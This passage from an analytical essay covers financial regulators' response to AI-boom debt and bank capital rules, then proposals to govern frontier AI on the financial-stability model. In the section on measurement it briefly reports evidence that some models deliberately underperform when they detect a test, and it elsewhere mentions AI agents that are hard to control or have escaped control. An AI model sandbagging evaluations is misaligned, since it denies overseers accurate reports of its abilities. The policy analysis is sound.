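Other deals put the debt in a separate company. In October 2025, Meta and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl set up a joint venture to build a $27 billion data-centre campus in Louisiana. The funds took 80% and Meta kept 20%. Meta rents the campus and can leave after a few years, but if it leaves, it guarantees part of the campus's value. Such a deal keeps most of the debt off the technology company's balance sheet in good times. But if demand for AI computing collapsed, Meta would have the most reason to leave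 and would owe the most under the guarantee.

Financing can also be circular. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and the AI company reports a successful fundraising round, although no outside customer has paid for anything. The chipmaker may have good reasons for the deal, since it knows the customer well. But if the AI company fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer. A lender that treated those sales as evidence of demand will then have misjudged both firms.

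Banks help finance the AI boom directly, by lending to the companies involved, and indirectly, by lending to the investors. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026), the Financial Policy Committee described a significant rise in hedge funds' borrowing to buy shares. The prime brokers that supply this credit, often parts of large banks, could take losses if share prices fell sharply. Banks also lend to other financial firms that lend to companies, and they pay outside investors to take on some of the risk of their loans. The committee worried that losses could return to the banks through these connections.

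### From share prices to debt

The first warnings were mostly about share prices. According to the minutes of the Federal Reserve's October 2025 interest-rate meeting, several participants raised the possibility of a disorderly fall in share prices if investors abruptly changed their minds about AI. The same month Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and then chair of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, told G20 finance ministers that asset prices might be out of line with an uncertain outlook. His warning covered markets in general, not AI in particular. In November 2025 the European Central Bank warned that sentiment could turn suddenly if earnings at AI-related companies disappointed.

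In early December 2025, the Bank of England said that risks to the British financial system had risen over the year, partly because of the stretched valuations of companies investing in AI. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the warning came with the first cut to British banks' capital requirements since the 2008 crisis. This must mean the first lasting cut, because the Bank had released the countercyclical buffer in 2016 and 2020.

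By July 2026 the Financial Policy Committee was paying much more attention to debt. It reported that AI-related companies' use of credit markets had "accelerated rapidly", in public bonds, private credit, leveraged loans and structured finance, and that the pace of investment was historically unprecedented. It had so far found little evidence that AI companies were crowding out other borrowers. It also noted that high share prices rested on forecasts of strong earnings, which depended on companies building the infrastructure on time, continuing to find finance and winning customers. These forecasts also matter to lenders, because companies need the earnings from their data centres to repay the loans that built them.

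In September, the committee judged that several weaknesses had become more likely to cause trouble together since its previous meeting. In the November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), it described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said its growth was tying parts of the global financial system more closely together. The committee had also become more concerned about crowding out. It said AI investment might be helping to push up real interest rates around the world, which would make borrowing more expensive for governments, households and unrelated businesses.

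The committee also warned in the November report about the technology itself. It said that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to align and control AI agents, and that cyberattacks and operational failures had become a more prominent threat to financial stability. AI systems could harm banks and markets in these ways even if companies built data centres without borrowing.

These warnings became more specific over the year, moving from share prices to the structure of the debt. Regulators noticed this boom promptly, so their failure to act cannot be explained by a failure to see it. But the warnings were conditional. The committee said in the same reports that AI investment was supporting growth and might raise productivity. No regulator can know yet whether the data centres will earn back their cost, and issuing a warning commits a regulator to much less than imposing a capital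 requirement does.

### The British decision of November 2026

The Financial Policy Committee kept the buffer at its neutral rate of 2% in July and November. In July it explained that a rate of about 2% would help banks absorb unexpected shocks without restricting lending. It also judged that British households and companies had low debts by historical standards and that banks had enough capital.

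The planned cut concerns other requirements. Press reports gave different sizes for it, because they were measuring different things:

| What the figure measures | Planned reduction, as a share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|
| Systemically important banks that lend mainly in Britain | 0.6 points, from 13.6% to 13% |
| All major British banks, on average | About 0.3 points |
| All major British banks, with changes to leverage rules included | About 0.5 points |

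The three figures, all from Business Quarter's *Bank proposes lower capital requirements for lenders* (2026), refer to Tier 1 capital, which is mostly common equity. On £100 billion of risk-weighted assets, the 0.6-point cut would free £600 million of capital. Domestic lenders get the largest reductions because the cut applies to a part of the requirement that rises with the share of a bank's lending that is in Britain.

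The Bank estimates that the wider package could support about £175 billion of extra lending. Al Bayan's *بنك إنجلترا يخفض متطلبات رأس المال للمصارف* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, gives about £100 billion for the change to domestic requirements alone. The estimates are consistent, since the domestic change is 0.3 points, a little over half of the package's 0.5.

None of this had taken effect by the end of November. The Prudential Regulation Authority still has to consult on the changes, and will do so in the first half of 2027, according to Now Finance's *【英倫銀行】擬降資本要求 額外釋放1750億英鎊*.

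### The Bank's reasons

In a December 2025 review, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee lowered its capital benchmark for the whole banking system from about 14% of risk-weighted assets to about 13%. The benchmark is the committee's estimate of the capital level that would do most for long-run growth. More capital makes loans slightly more expensive but helps prevent crises, which greatly reduce output. The best level is the point at which the harm from a further increase would equal the benefit. In the Bank's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026), published in July, the committee explained that some banks had become less important to the system over ten years and that banks measured risk better. It also said that its own active use of the countercyclical buffer was one reason future crises would be rarer and less damaging.

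In giving that last reason, the committee was treating its readiness to vary the buffer as a partial substitute for permanent capital. This makes sense if the committee will raise the buffer above 2% when risks rise, or at least have 2% to release when losses arrive. It has never set a rate above 2%, and it had only 1% to release when the pandemic arrived in 2020.

The committee also wanted to remove overlaps between three requirements that depend on how much a bank lends at home: the countercyclical buffer, a buffer for domestically important banks, and an extra requirement for having too many loans in one place. When the committee raised its neutral buffer from 1% to 2%, the supervisor cut fixed requirements to compensate. The November plan cuts them further for the same purpose. According to Business Quarter, the Bank's stress tests had also not shown that banks with mostly domestic loans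 were more exposed to a downturn.

The leverage rules had no such adjustment after 2019. A leverage ratio compares a bank's capital with its total exposures, regardless of their estimated risk. The British version includes a countercyclical leverage buffer equal to 35% of the ordinary countercyclical buffer, so raising the ordinary buffer to 2% also raised the leverage requirement by up to 0.7 percentage points. The committee called this an unintended consequence and proposed in July to abolish the leverage buffer.

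Under the old rules, a bank that lends only in Britain and has a systemic buffer of 2% needs capital equal to 4.65% of its exposures, made up of a 3.25% minimum, 0.7% for the countercyclical part and 0.7% for the systemic part. The proposal would lower this formal requirement to 4.25%, made up of a 3% minimum, a general leverage buffer of 0.25% and 1% for the systemic part. For a bank with the same systemic buffer but only a quarter of its lending in Britain, and the rest in countries with no countercyclical buffer, the requirement would rise slightly, from about 4.1% to 4.25%. After allowing for related changes to its stress test, the Bank expected the package to lower the leverage ratio that large banks must maintain by about 0.2 percentage points in aggregate.

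The Bank's behaviour is therefore less contradictory than the headlines suggest. Most of the relief goes to banks that lend to British households and businesses, and these banks are not the obvious financiers of American data centres. The relief also replaces some capital that the Bank cannot release in a crisis with capital that it can. But in July the Bank's committee said it would check whether its leverage proposals left any weakness in financial markets, where banks finance hedge funds.

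### Was it pressure?

Al Bayan reports that banks and the government were pressing harder for relief, particularly after an increase in bank taxes. A few weeks before the decision, the Chancellor, John Healey, had called for bolder cuts in regulation. UK Finance, the banks' association, proposed changes that it said would free about £250 billion, presumably of lending capacity, even if banks paid half of the released capital to shareholders. In November 2024, an earlier Chancellor had asked the committee to look for ways finance could contribute more to growth, and the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) describes part of the committee's 2025 work as a response to that request.

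The Bank of England proposed a smaller cut in capital requirements than banks had asked for and argued publicly against a larger one. Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026) quotes the committee's warning that "Reducing capital requirements much further would risk financial instability." The committee added that deeper cuts would leave banks less able to absorb shocks and could undermine international standards. Morningstar's *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) reports the committee's argument that markets would lose confidence sooner in a bank with less capital once losses appeared, and that borrowers would end up paying more.

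It is hard to tell from outside whether the committee held its position or conceded part of it. The technical arguments for removing overlaps are respectable, and the Bank had been making similar trades between fixed and releasable capital since 2016. The arguments for lowering the total are weaker. The Bank found in July that a shortage of capital had not materially constrained sustainable lending, and it expected lower requirements to work mainly by making loans cheaper. Banks therefore might not use the £175 billion of capacity. Major British banks returned £9.2 billion to shareholders in the third quarter of 2026, and some respondents to the Bank's review expected a cut to lead to more such payouts.

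Respondents also disagreed about the 13% benchmark. Some pointed out that it is towards the low end of academic estimates of the best level, and thought that greater economic risks were a reason to keep requirements where they were or raise them. Others replied that banks had come through recent shocks well and that regulators could now wind up a failing bank with less damage. The first group doubted that regulators could do this, because governments had intervened heavily outside the normal procedures in recent banking troubles abroad. Banks thought the lower benchmark would change little by itself, since actual requirements had been gradually falling anyway.

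The timing is also awkward because gross lending to British households and businesses was 9% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and the committee thought that several risks were becoming more likely to occur together. Gross lending counts new loans without subtracting repayments, so the figure does not show that total debt grew by 9%. Still, Spain's regulators loosened their provisioning rule in similar circumstances in 2004, when banks were profitable, bad loans were few and the technical arguments for loosening were sensible.

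The ECB (2026) announced on 19 November that it would keep capital requirements for the banks it supervises broadly stable for 2027.

### American regulators eased on several fronts

In the United States, where the buffer has always been zero, regulators loosened other rules as the AI boom grew. On 25 November 2025, the Federal Reserve and the two other federal bank regulators finalised a lower leverage requirement for the eight largest banking groups, which took full effect in April 2026. For each parent company, the new rule replaced a two-percentage-point addition to the 3% minimum with a smaller one, equal to half of the group's surcharge for systemic importance. Regulators estimated that required capital would fall by about $13 billion at the parent companies and by more than $200 billion at their bank subsidiaries. Most of the capital released at the subsidiaries would have to stay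 in the group, because the parents' other requirements still applied.

The regulators argued that a leverage ratio should be a backstop. It requires as much capital for a US government bond as for a risky loan, so a bank at the limit has a reason to avoid safe, low-profit business such as trading government bonds. Michael Barr, a member of the Federal Reserve's Board who voted against the change, replied that it would weaken the bank subsidiaries and would probably do little to help the government bond market in times of stress.

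The Federal Reserve also proposed changes to its stress tests in 2025. It wanted to average each bank's results over two years, so that capital requirements would vary less from year to year, and to publish its models and scenarios for comment before using them. Banks had long complained that they could not see how the Federal Reserve calculated the results used to set their capital requirements. Barr objected that banks could adjust their business to fit the published models, which would make the tests easier to pass without making the banks safer.

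On 5 December 2025, two of the three regulators withdrew their 2013 guidance on leveraged lending. Under the guidance, a loan raised concern if it left the borrower owing more than six times its annual earnings. The regulators said the guidance had been too restrictive and had driven this lending to firms outside their supervision. The evidence on leakage makes that plausible. But withdrawing the guidance may bring some of the riskiest loans back to the banks when lenders are already competing hard to make them. The Bank of England expects AI companies to raise more money in 2027 in several markets, including leveraged finance.

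None of these measures was about AI, and each has its own rationale. Together they weaken Quarles's 2019 argument for keeping the American buffer at zero, which was that high permanent requirements and demanding stress tests already gave the protection the buffer was meant to give. A regulator that relaxes both would need a new reason for a zero buffer, such as evidence that the requirements are still high enough.

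### Why the buffer reaches so little of this boom

The countercyclical buffer would do little to help a regulator slow the AI boom because it applies only to banks. Raising it requires banks to hold more capital, but does not increase borrowing costs for hyperscalers that sell bonds to pension funds and insurers, or constrain those that spend their own profits.

The buffer also treats all lending alike. If a bank has £500 billion of risk-weighted assets in Britain, including £10 billion of AI-related loans, a one-point rise in the buffer requires £5 billion more capital. Of that, £4.9 billion is for mortgages, loans to shops and farms, and other assets unrelated to AI. The rise gives the bank no more reason to cut its AI loans than any others, and if the AI loans are the most profitable, it may cut other lending first. Across the economy, the cost would fall mainly on borrowers who had nothing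 to do with the boom.

The buffer's reach is also limited by location, because the rate on a loan is set by the borrower's country. When a British bank lends to a data centre in Texas, the American rate of zero applies instead of the Financial Policy Committee's 2%. The committee could require British banks to hold more capital against such loans, but other countries' banks could then take the business.

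Finally, the credit-to-GDP gap would hardly respond to the boom, although it does count the bonds. American GDP is roughly $31 trillion, so $305 billion of hyperscaler bonds is about 1% of it. Even if every dollar were additional borrowing in the United States and the gap started at zero, the Basel guide would still give a buffer of zero, because it calls for one only when the gap exceeds 2 percentage points. In an economy that size, with credit at 150% of GDP and nominal growth of 5% a year, credit has to grow by about $2.3 trillion a year to keep the ratio steady. The hyperscalers' bonds could make up an eighth of that without moving the gap. The signal is no stronger in Britain, where household and company debts are low by historical standards.

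So the Bank of England's decision to leave the buffer at 2% is poor evidence that it was unwilling to restrain the AI boom, because a rate of 2.5% or 3% would not have restrained it. The argument for a higher rate has to be that it would make banks more resilient. If AI shares and bonds crash, banks could lose money through hedge funds, private credit funds and a general recession, and a larger buffer would help them absorb all of these losses. A committee that saw several risks rising together could reasonably have gone above its neutral rate for that reason. The Bank's committee decided that low domestic debts and strong banks outweighed the risks from abroad, much as the Federal Reserve's majority judged in 2019 that strong households and banks outweighed risky companies.

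### Tools that could reach it

Regulators also have more targeted tools. They can require more capital for one kind of loan, as the Swiss did for mortgages. A similar requirement for loans to data centres, or to the funds that finance them, would not affect other borrowers. But regulators would have to define an AI loan, which is harder than defining a mortgage. A loan to a cloud company may pay for AI chips, ordinary servers or an office, and the borrower would have an incentive to report whichever use makes the loan cheapest. Existing limits on how much a bank can lend to one borrower reduce concentration, but a bank can still lend to ten companies that depend on the same customer.

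The Bank of England's proposed general leverage buffer could cover some of banks' business with financial markets. A leverage ratio ignores risk weights, so it includes even lending with very low risk weights, such as much of the secured credit that banks give to hedge funds. The committee said in July that it could consider raising the buffer above 0.25% if risks grew. The buffer would apply to the whole bank, so it would not target AI specifically.

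Regulators could demand larger deposits from investors who borrow to buy shares. The Federal Reserve has had the power to set these margin requirements since 1934 and changed them often until 1974, when it set the current 50%. A higher requirement would directly target one of the practices that worried the Bank of England in July. Hedge funds can partly avoid it by using derivatives, which give them the gains and losses on shares they do not own.

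Bonds and private credit are the largest gap. Rules for insurers and investment funds could limit how much AI debt they hold, or require funds to keep enough cash to repay investors who want to leave. By July 2026, some private credit funds sold to the public were already limiting withdrawals. But other regulators usually set the rules for insurers and funds, to protect policyholders and investors, so a committee that wants to use them to restrain a boom has to persuade those regulators.

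The Bank of England has mostly responded to the growth of AI finance by gathering information. In July it published a framework for monitoring the risks, and it was running an exercise with banks and private-market investors to find out how each would behave under stress and how that would affect the others. It also asked firms to make sure they understood their own exposures. This work is useful because so much of the debt is opaque, and a regulator could hardly design a targeted requirement without it. It is also what one would expect from a regulator with inaction bias. It will be easier to tell whether the Bank is gathering information because it needs it or because it is reluctant to act once the results of the exercise are in and the committee has to decide what to do with them.

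### Interest rates, the older way

Raising interest rates, the tool Martin was defending in 1955, does affect the whole boom. It makes bonds, bank loans and private credit all more expensive, and it lowers the present value of profits that a company hopes to earn in ten years. In November 2026, the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee raised its main interest rate to 4% (Bank of England, *Bank rate increased to 4%*, 2026).

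The Bank attributed higher interest rates that autumn mainly to inflation. In the November stability report, the Financial Policy Committee said that war in the Middle East had raised energy prices, which added to inflation and contributed to higher interest rates. British government bond yields had risen mainly because investors expected the Bank to raise its rate, an expectation the committee attributed to energy prices and resilient growth. AI was an indirect factor in this account, since AI investment was helping to support world growth and its demand for funding may have been pushing up real interest rates.

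If that is right, the boom was making its own borrowing more expensive before any regulator tried to do so. The increase may matter little to the companies at the centre of the boom. An extra quarter of a percentage point on $305 billion of bonds costs about $760 million a year, spread over several of the most profitable companies in the world. A data-centre operator with heavy debts would feel the increase much more, and so would a household renewing its mortgage. The Financial Policy Committee was already concerned that higher rates and living costs were leaving some households with less money to spare.

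A central bank could stop the boom by raising interest rates far enough, but that would cause a recession for everyone else. The Bank of England was therefore not trying to restrain investment in AI in November 2026, when it was raising rates to deal with inflation while planning to let banks lend with less capital.

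## Proposals to regulate AI on the financial-stability model, and how far the comparison holds

Bank capital and interest rates affect AI developers only through the cost and supply of money. Some writers want to regulate the technology itself, through institutions modelled on those that protect financial stability. The best-known proposal is *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), by Ian Bremmer, who heads the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. They called their approach "technoprudentialism", by analogy with macroprudential regulation.

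### A stability board for AI

The plan has three international bodies. A scientific panel, like the UN's climate panel, would tell governments what AI can do and what harm it might cause. An arms-control arrangement centred on the United States and China would monitor advanced chips and data centres. A Geotechnology Stability Board, modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), would watch for threats to the whole system and respond to crises. The FSB brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the major economies.

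Bremmer and Suleyman describe the new board as technocratic but do not list its members. They expect national regulators and international standard setters to support it. The board would also work directly with the largest technology companies, which Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) compares to systemically important banks. Companies would help write the rules, but states would keep a final veto.

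The board would assess weaknesses, coordinate national responses and stop companies from sheltering in the country with the laxest rules. It would also need the much stronger power to take down an extremely dangerous model that someone had put online for anyone to download, or to direct national authorities to do so.

Most of the plan concerns resilience and crisis management. It has no equivalent of a buffer that rises during a boom, and Bremmer and Suleyman want to avoid stifling innovation. Their principle of precaution comes closest to restraint, since it would require a developer to show that a system is reasonably safe before governments had to deal with any harm.

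### Is financial stability above politics?

Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023) makes the political case for copying financial regulators. It argues that macroprudential bodies operate "largely above normal politics and geopolitics" because everyone recognises how important financial stability is as a public good. In GZERO Media's *Can we govern AI before it's too late?*, Bremmer similarly hoped that AI governance could avoid "getting bogged down by everyday politics and geopolitics".

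The record does not support this description. Finance ministries sit on most national stability committees, and Spain loosened its provisioning rule during a boom under pressure from its banks. But politics did not always prevent tightening. The evidence for an election effect is weak, and countries used the buffer more often where a ministry or committee set it.

The FSB is political by design. Under the *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012), deputy finance ministers sit in its governing Plenary beside central bank governors and heads of supervision. In the membership list as amended in 2018, 21 of the 24 countries and territories had a finance ministry or treasury as a member. The Plenary decides by consensus, so a determined government can hold up a decision.

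In *Multilateralism, Utopia and the Financial Stability Board*, a July 2026 speech, the FSB's secretary general said that members were still cooperating but that their consensus had changed. The secretary general explained that finance ministries connect the board to their governments' priorities, which change with political leadership. American politicians have also attacked the board directly. Petrou, in *Why the World Needs a Financial Stability Board*, wrote after the 2024 election that two Republicans competing to chair the House Financial Services Committee had promised to dismantle the board's work on banking, insurance and securities.

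The FSB also cannot compel anyone. It cannot fine a country, overrule a national regulator or give orders to a bank, and Article 23 of its charter says the charter is "not intended to create any legal rights or obligations". Members commit to applying international standards and undergoing peer review, and the FSB can report publicly on how well they have done.

The board's work on AI has stayed within these limits. In an August letter, its chair, Andrew Bailey, asked authorities to support the safe release of frontier models, the most capable ones, mainly because they might enable cyberattacks (FSB, 2026). The board has also drafted 12 practices for financial firms that use AI. *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (Freas, Werry and Simon, 2026) describes them as nonbinding.

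The Basel Committee has no legal force, yet almost every country in Edge and Liang's sample adopted working rules for the buffer. But most had not raised it by 2019. An international AI board without legal force might similarly persuade governments to create powers over AI but be unable to make them use those powers. The power to take down a dangerous model would require national laws or a treaty, and therefore the consent of the governments whose rivalry Bremmer and Suleyman describe.

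### Who could order a developer to stop?

The European Union has the clearest power. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026 and mainly concern models that companies put on the European market. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta 2026) points out that some duties apply during development, but that systems a company builds purely for its own use remain largely outside the Act.

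The US government has improvised with export controls. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used them to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic turned the models off for every customer, presumably because it had no quick way to check nationality.

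The controls lasted 18 days. The department lifted them on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

The episode shows that a government department can act against a leading developer within days, without the long delays of the countercyclical buffer. But the directive only restricted who could use Anthropic's models and did not require the company to stop training new ones. Congress had no dedicated AI law at the time, only proposals such as the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) mentions the draft alongside OpenAI's own blueprint for federal rules.

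British powers are more indirect. The government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but ministers set it up without the legal power to block them. The data protection regulator can order a company to stop processing personal data unlawfully, which could interrupt training, but only on privacy grounds. Financial regulators can make rules for outside suppliers that the Treasury has designated as critical to the financial sector. If the Treasury designated an AI company, the regulators could restrict its services to banks but could not stop it from developing a model.

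### A FINRA for AI

The dispute over Fable 5 added to interest in a permanent regulator. The leading American idea in the summer of 2026 came from the regulation of brokers rather than banks. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation funded by the brokerage industry, writes and enforces rules for brokers under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

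Mark Thomas, a lawyer by training, proposed a version of FINRA for AI in April. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) recounts that Google adopted the structure in June, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis called for it in July, and the White House began reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the tests, the funding and the SEC's role were still unclear.

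Under Google's proposal, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but developers would later have to do so to sell in the United States.

Thomas prefers a private board partly because American presidents can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Any agency that supervised AI would therefore follow the party in power, while a nonprofit board could choose and dismiss its own members. For financial stability, by contrast, the legislature usually gives power to a public body and tries to protect that body from politicians.

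Thomas also expects that the private body, left alone, would write one set of rules that satisfied the law and then stop. He would let the supervising agency request a rule by a deadline and write its own if the response is inadequate. Few bank regulators faced a similar threat when they left the buffer at zero. But the threat depends on an agency that he expects to follow the party in power, so under a government that wanted no rule, the agency could just not ask for one.

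Another of his safeguards could cause delay. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, and Thomas wants a similar majority of independents. But he would require each new independent to win the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independents. With 10 industry governors, five could block any candidate they thought too strict.

Some critics of the plan accept much of its purpose. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare industry funding with the credit-rating agencies, which took money from the companies whose bonds they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 crisis. They want money from outside the industry to fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested". AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and would have to commit money and model access together for several years so that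 they could not quietly withdraw either. The three also doubt that allies would accept an American industry body as a judge of international standards.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says the government must keep the authority to act when private assurers fail. Thomas's plan would partly meet this requirement, because the supervising agency could enforce the rules itself.

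### A countercyclical buffer for AI

Mehta's proposal is much closer to the bank buffer. It applies to systems that AI companies use internally, which often include their most capable models and which few laws cover. A government coordinator would receive reports of dangerous abilities and security failures, pass them to expert groups that have plans ready, and compare risks across companies. Mehta would begin with a voluntary pilot and hopes legislation would follow.

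The second part of the scheme sets requirements that rise with a model's risk, just as a bank's capital requirements rise with its risk-weighted assets. Mehta would also tighten them for everyone when AI capabilities advance quickly and relax them when progress slows. The table compares the bank buffer with its closest equivalents in the proposals by Mehta and Thomas.

| Part | Bank buffer | AI equivalent |
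|---|---|---|
| Warning signal | Credit-to-GDP gap | Index of how fast capabilities are rising |
| Adjustable requirement | Capital | Testing, audits, isolation, slower deployment |
| Who sets it | Central bank, regulator, committee or ministry | Government coordinator, or industry body under an agency |
| Firms it binds | Banks lending in the country | A few developers of the largest models |
| Routes around it | Foreign branches, bonds, private credit | Foreign developers, downloadable models, evasion of thresholds |
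| Release | When losses arrive | When progress slows or a developer repairs a fault |

### What could replace the credit gap

Mehta's substitute for the credit gap is a Capability Surge Index. It starts with a risk score for each model:

score = training compute × autonomy × reach

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to create the model, adjusted to give its effective scale. Autonomy is how freely the model can act, and reach is how many people and systems it could affect. Both run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level of the most autonomous or most widely deployed system so far. The index is the growth rate of the combined score of the leading companies' models. Two faster signals supplement it: results on standard tests of AI agents, and whether models have crossed danger thresholds announced in advance.

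The scaling causes a problem similar to the inflated trend in the credit gap. Suppose three companies have models with equal compute, reach and autonomy. Each model scores 1, for a total of 3. One company then replaces its model with one that is twice as autonomous but has the same compute and reach. On a proportional scale, the new model scores 1 and the other two fall to 0.5, so the total drops from 3 to 2. The index measures growth in that total, so it turns negative because one model became more autonomous.

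Extra compute would often hide this effect, and the agent tests should still detect the leap. The coordinator could also correct the index easily by measuring autonomy against a fixed base year, much as statisticians do with prices. But the example shows that a reasonable index can easily move in the wrong direction, and AI lacks a long history of crises, like the one behind the credit gap, that could reveal such faults.

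The underlying measurements are also poor. Nguyen and colleagues observe that models soon reach the top score on any given test, that evaluators often leave out the margin of error, and that a certificate goes out of date when a company changes its system. Mehta cites evidence that some models deliberately underperform when they detect a test. Banks also make their loans look better than they are, but an auditor can check the loans against contracts and payments, whereas no accounting rule requires the figures for an AI system's abilities to be consistent with one another.

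A deeper problem is that the index measures speed. If danger depends mainly on what models can already do, steady progress could make them much more dangerous without any surge. Mehta partly addresses this by setting higher requirements for riskier models at all times. The countercyclical part would then address only the pressure on companies to hurry because their competitors are hurrying.

Under Mehta's proposal, the coordinator would have to respond publicly to the index but could depart from it when setting requirements, as with the Basel guide. That discretion could allow the same inaction bias.

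### Requirements, and the developers they bind

Capital is a single quantity, measured in money. Safety work has no such common unit, so Mehta proposes to count hours of expert testing, weighted by each tester's independence and access:

testing score = sum of (hours × independence × access)

As an illustration, Mehta gives full access to a model's internal workings a weight of 1 and access only through the public interface a weight of 0.2. If a company's own staff test a model for 1,000 hours with full access and an independence weight of 0.5, they contribute 500 points. Fully independent outsiders who test it for 1,000 hours with only public access contribute 200 points, and would need 2,500 hours to match the staff. The company decides how much access to give, so it influences how much outside testing can count. Nguyen and colleagues report that companies currently grant access at their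 own discretion, one release at a time.

Companies could also meet a target for hours without making a model safer, just as banks have chosen favourable assumptions when calculating risk-weighted assets. The Basel Committee responded with a floor, which stops a bank's own model from reducing its total below 72.5% of the figure from a standard method. A bank with £60 billion on its own model and £100 billion on the standard one must count £72.5 billion. Mehta would give evaluators standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, and publish the result beside the company's own score. This would help with honest differences in judgement, but a standard table for autonomy would be far harder to write than one for mortgages.

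The requirement also serves a different purpose from bank capital, which absorbs losses. Past hours of testing cannot make up for harm that a company's model causes. Controls such as isolating a model from the internet are more like a buffer, because they can limit the damage from an undiscovered fault. Limits on how fast companies can deploy models are a direct form of restraint.

An AI authority would oversee far fewer firms than a bank regulator. Thomas would begin with developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, which he says only a handful of models on the market reach. The authority could know each company well, but each would have a lot to lose from a strict rule, and its engineers would usually know more than the authority's.

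As training becomes more efficient, developers can also build equally capable models that fall below a fixed threshold. Bremmer and Suleyman noted in 2023 that, three years after OpenAI released its GPT-3 model, open-source teams had matched its performance with models less than a sixtieth of the size. If training needs fell in the same proportion, a model that once took 10²⁶ calculations would need about 1.7 × 10²⁴, and the rule would no longer cover it. Thomas wants the supervising agency to update the threshold and eventually replace it with a test of capability.

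### Routes around the rules

Under the bank buffer's reciprocity rule, the borrower's country sets the buffer rate, which limits foreign competition. Google's long-term proposal for AI, as Thomas describes it, would have each country test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals. This would spare companies repeated tests but give less protection than the buffer's rule, because the developer's home country might test leniently.

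In the meantime, Thomas would stop American cloud companies from offering a foreign model until the new body had certified it. Companies that deploy downloadable models in the United States would have to make sure the models complied, since the developers may have no reason to cooperate. He concedes that determined individuals would still get access, but expects the rules to cover most business use. The rules would not slow a foreign developer that did not need American customers.

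Leakage may also matter more for AI than for credit. A limit on credit can keep most of its effect even when some lending escapes it, but Bremmer and Suleyman argue that AI safety depends on the weakest point, because a single dangerous model could do enormous damage.

A hypothetical example shows when they would be right. Five developers each have a 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If the chances are independent, the yearly risk of at least one catastrophe is about 9.6%. A rule that reduces the chance to 0.5% for four of them lowers the total to 3.9%, even if the fifth ignores it. If the fifth responds by racing ahead and its chance triples to 6%, the total is 7.9%. Its chance would have to nearly quadruple, to about 7.8%, for the rule to have no benefit.

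Partial coverage can therefore be worth having if the main danger is accidents and developers outside the rule do not respond much. It does far less if one developer outside the rule already poses most of the risk. Mehta thinks agreement among the United States, the European Union and one other large jurisdiction would help a great deal. That is plausible in the first case, but it depends heavily on whether the third jurisdiction is China.

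### When to release, and what cannot be undone

Bank regulators release the buffer when losses arrive. AI has no equivalent moment, because serious harm caused by a model would usually justify more testing and tighter controls on developers rather than relief.

Mehta would relax requirements when AI progress slows, partly because rules that can loosen as well as tighten may better survive changes of government. But after a credit bust, borrowers have repaid or defaulted on much of the risky debt, whereas after a slowdown in AI, the capable models are still running and people may still be finding dangerous uses for them.

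Fixing a fault is a better reason to release a model. An authority that holds back a model because of a particular fault can release it once the developer has fixed the fault and someone else has checked the fix. The Fable 5 controls ended roughly this way, when the government accepted Anthropic's security commitments, although the two sides negotiated informally and outsiders had little basis for judging whether the commitments were sufficient. Release might also help in an emergency such as a wave of cyberattacks, if an authority gave defenders a restricted model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers could exploit them.

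Whether an authority can reverse a mistake depends on how the developer released the model. Anthropic could turn off Fable 5 because the model ran on computers that the company controlled or could cut off. But people who have copied a downloadable model can keep using it after the original disappears. Bremmer and Suleyman give the example of Meta's Llama-1, which leaked onto the internet within days of its debut in 2023. Their proposed board could have ordered websites to remove the model, but it could not have recovered every copy.

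Central banks can lend to the banking system in a crisis if buffers prove too small. Mehta notes that nothing similar exists for an AI system that has escaped control, so more depends on precautions taken beforehand. This is a good argument for strict rules before the release of downloadable models, but a weaker one for models that a company can withdraw in an afternoon. Excess caution can also do irreversible harm. If a rule delays a treatment and a patient dies waiting for it, relaxing the rule later does not help that patient.

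### Two authorities that do nothing

Imagine two countries, Arden and Belmont, where developers release a large model every four months. In Arden, they can release it without independent testing unless the AI authority votes to require 60 days of it. In Belmont, every large model must undergo 60 days of independent testing unless the authority votes to drop the requirement. The two authorities' members are equally competent and equally inclined to wait for more evidence.

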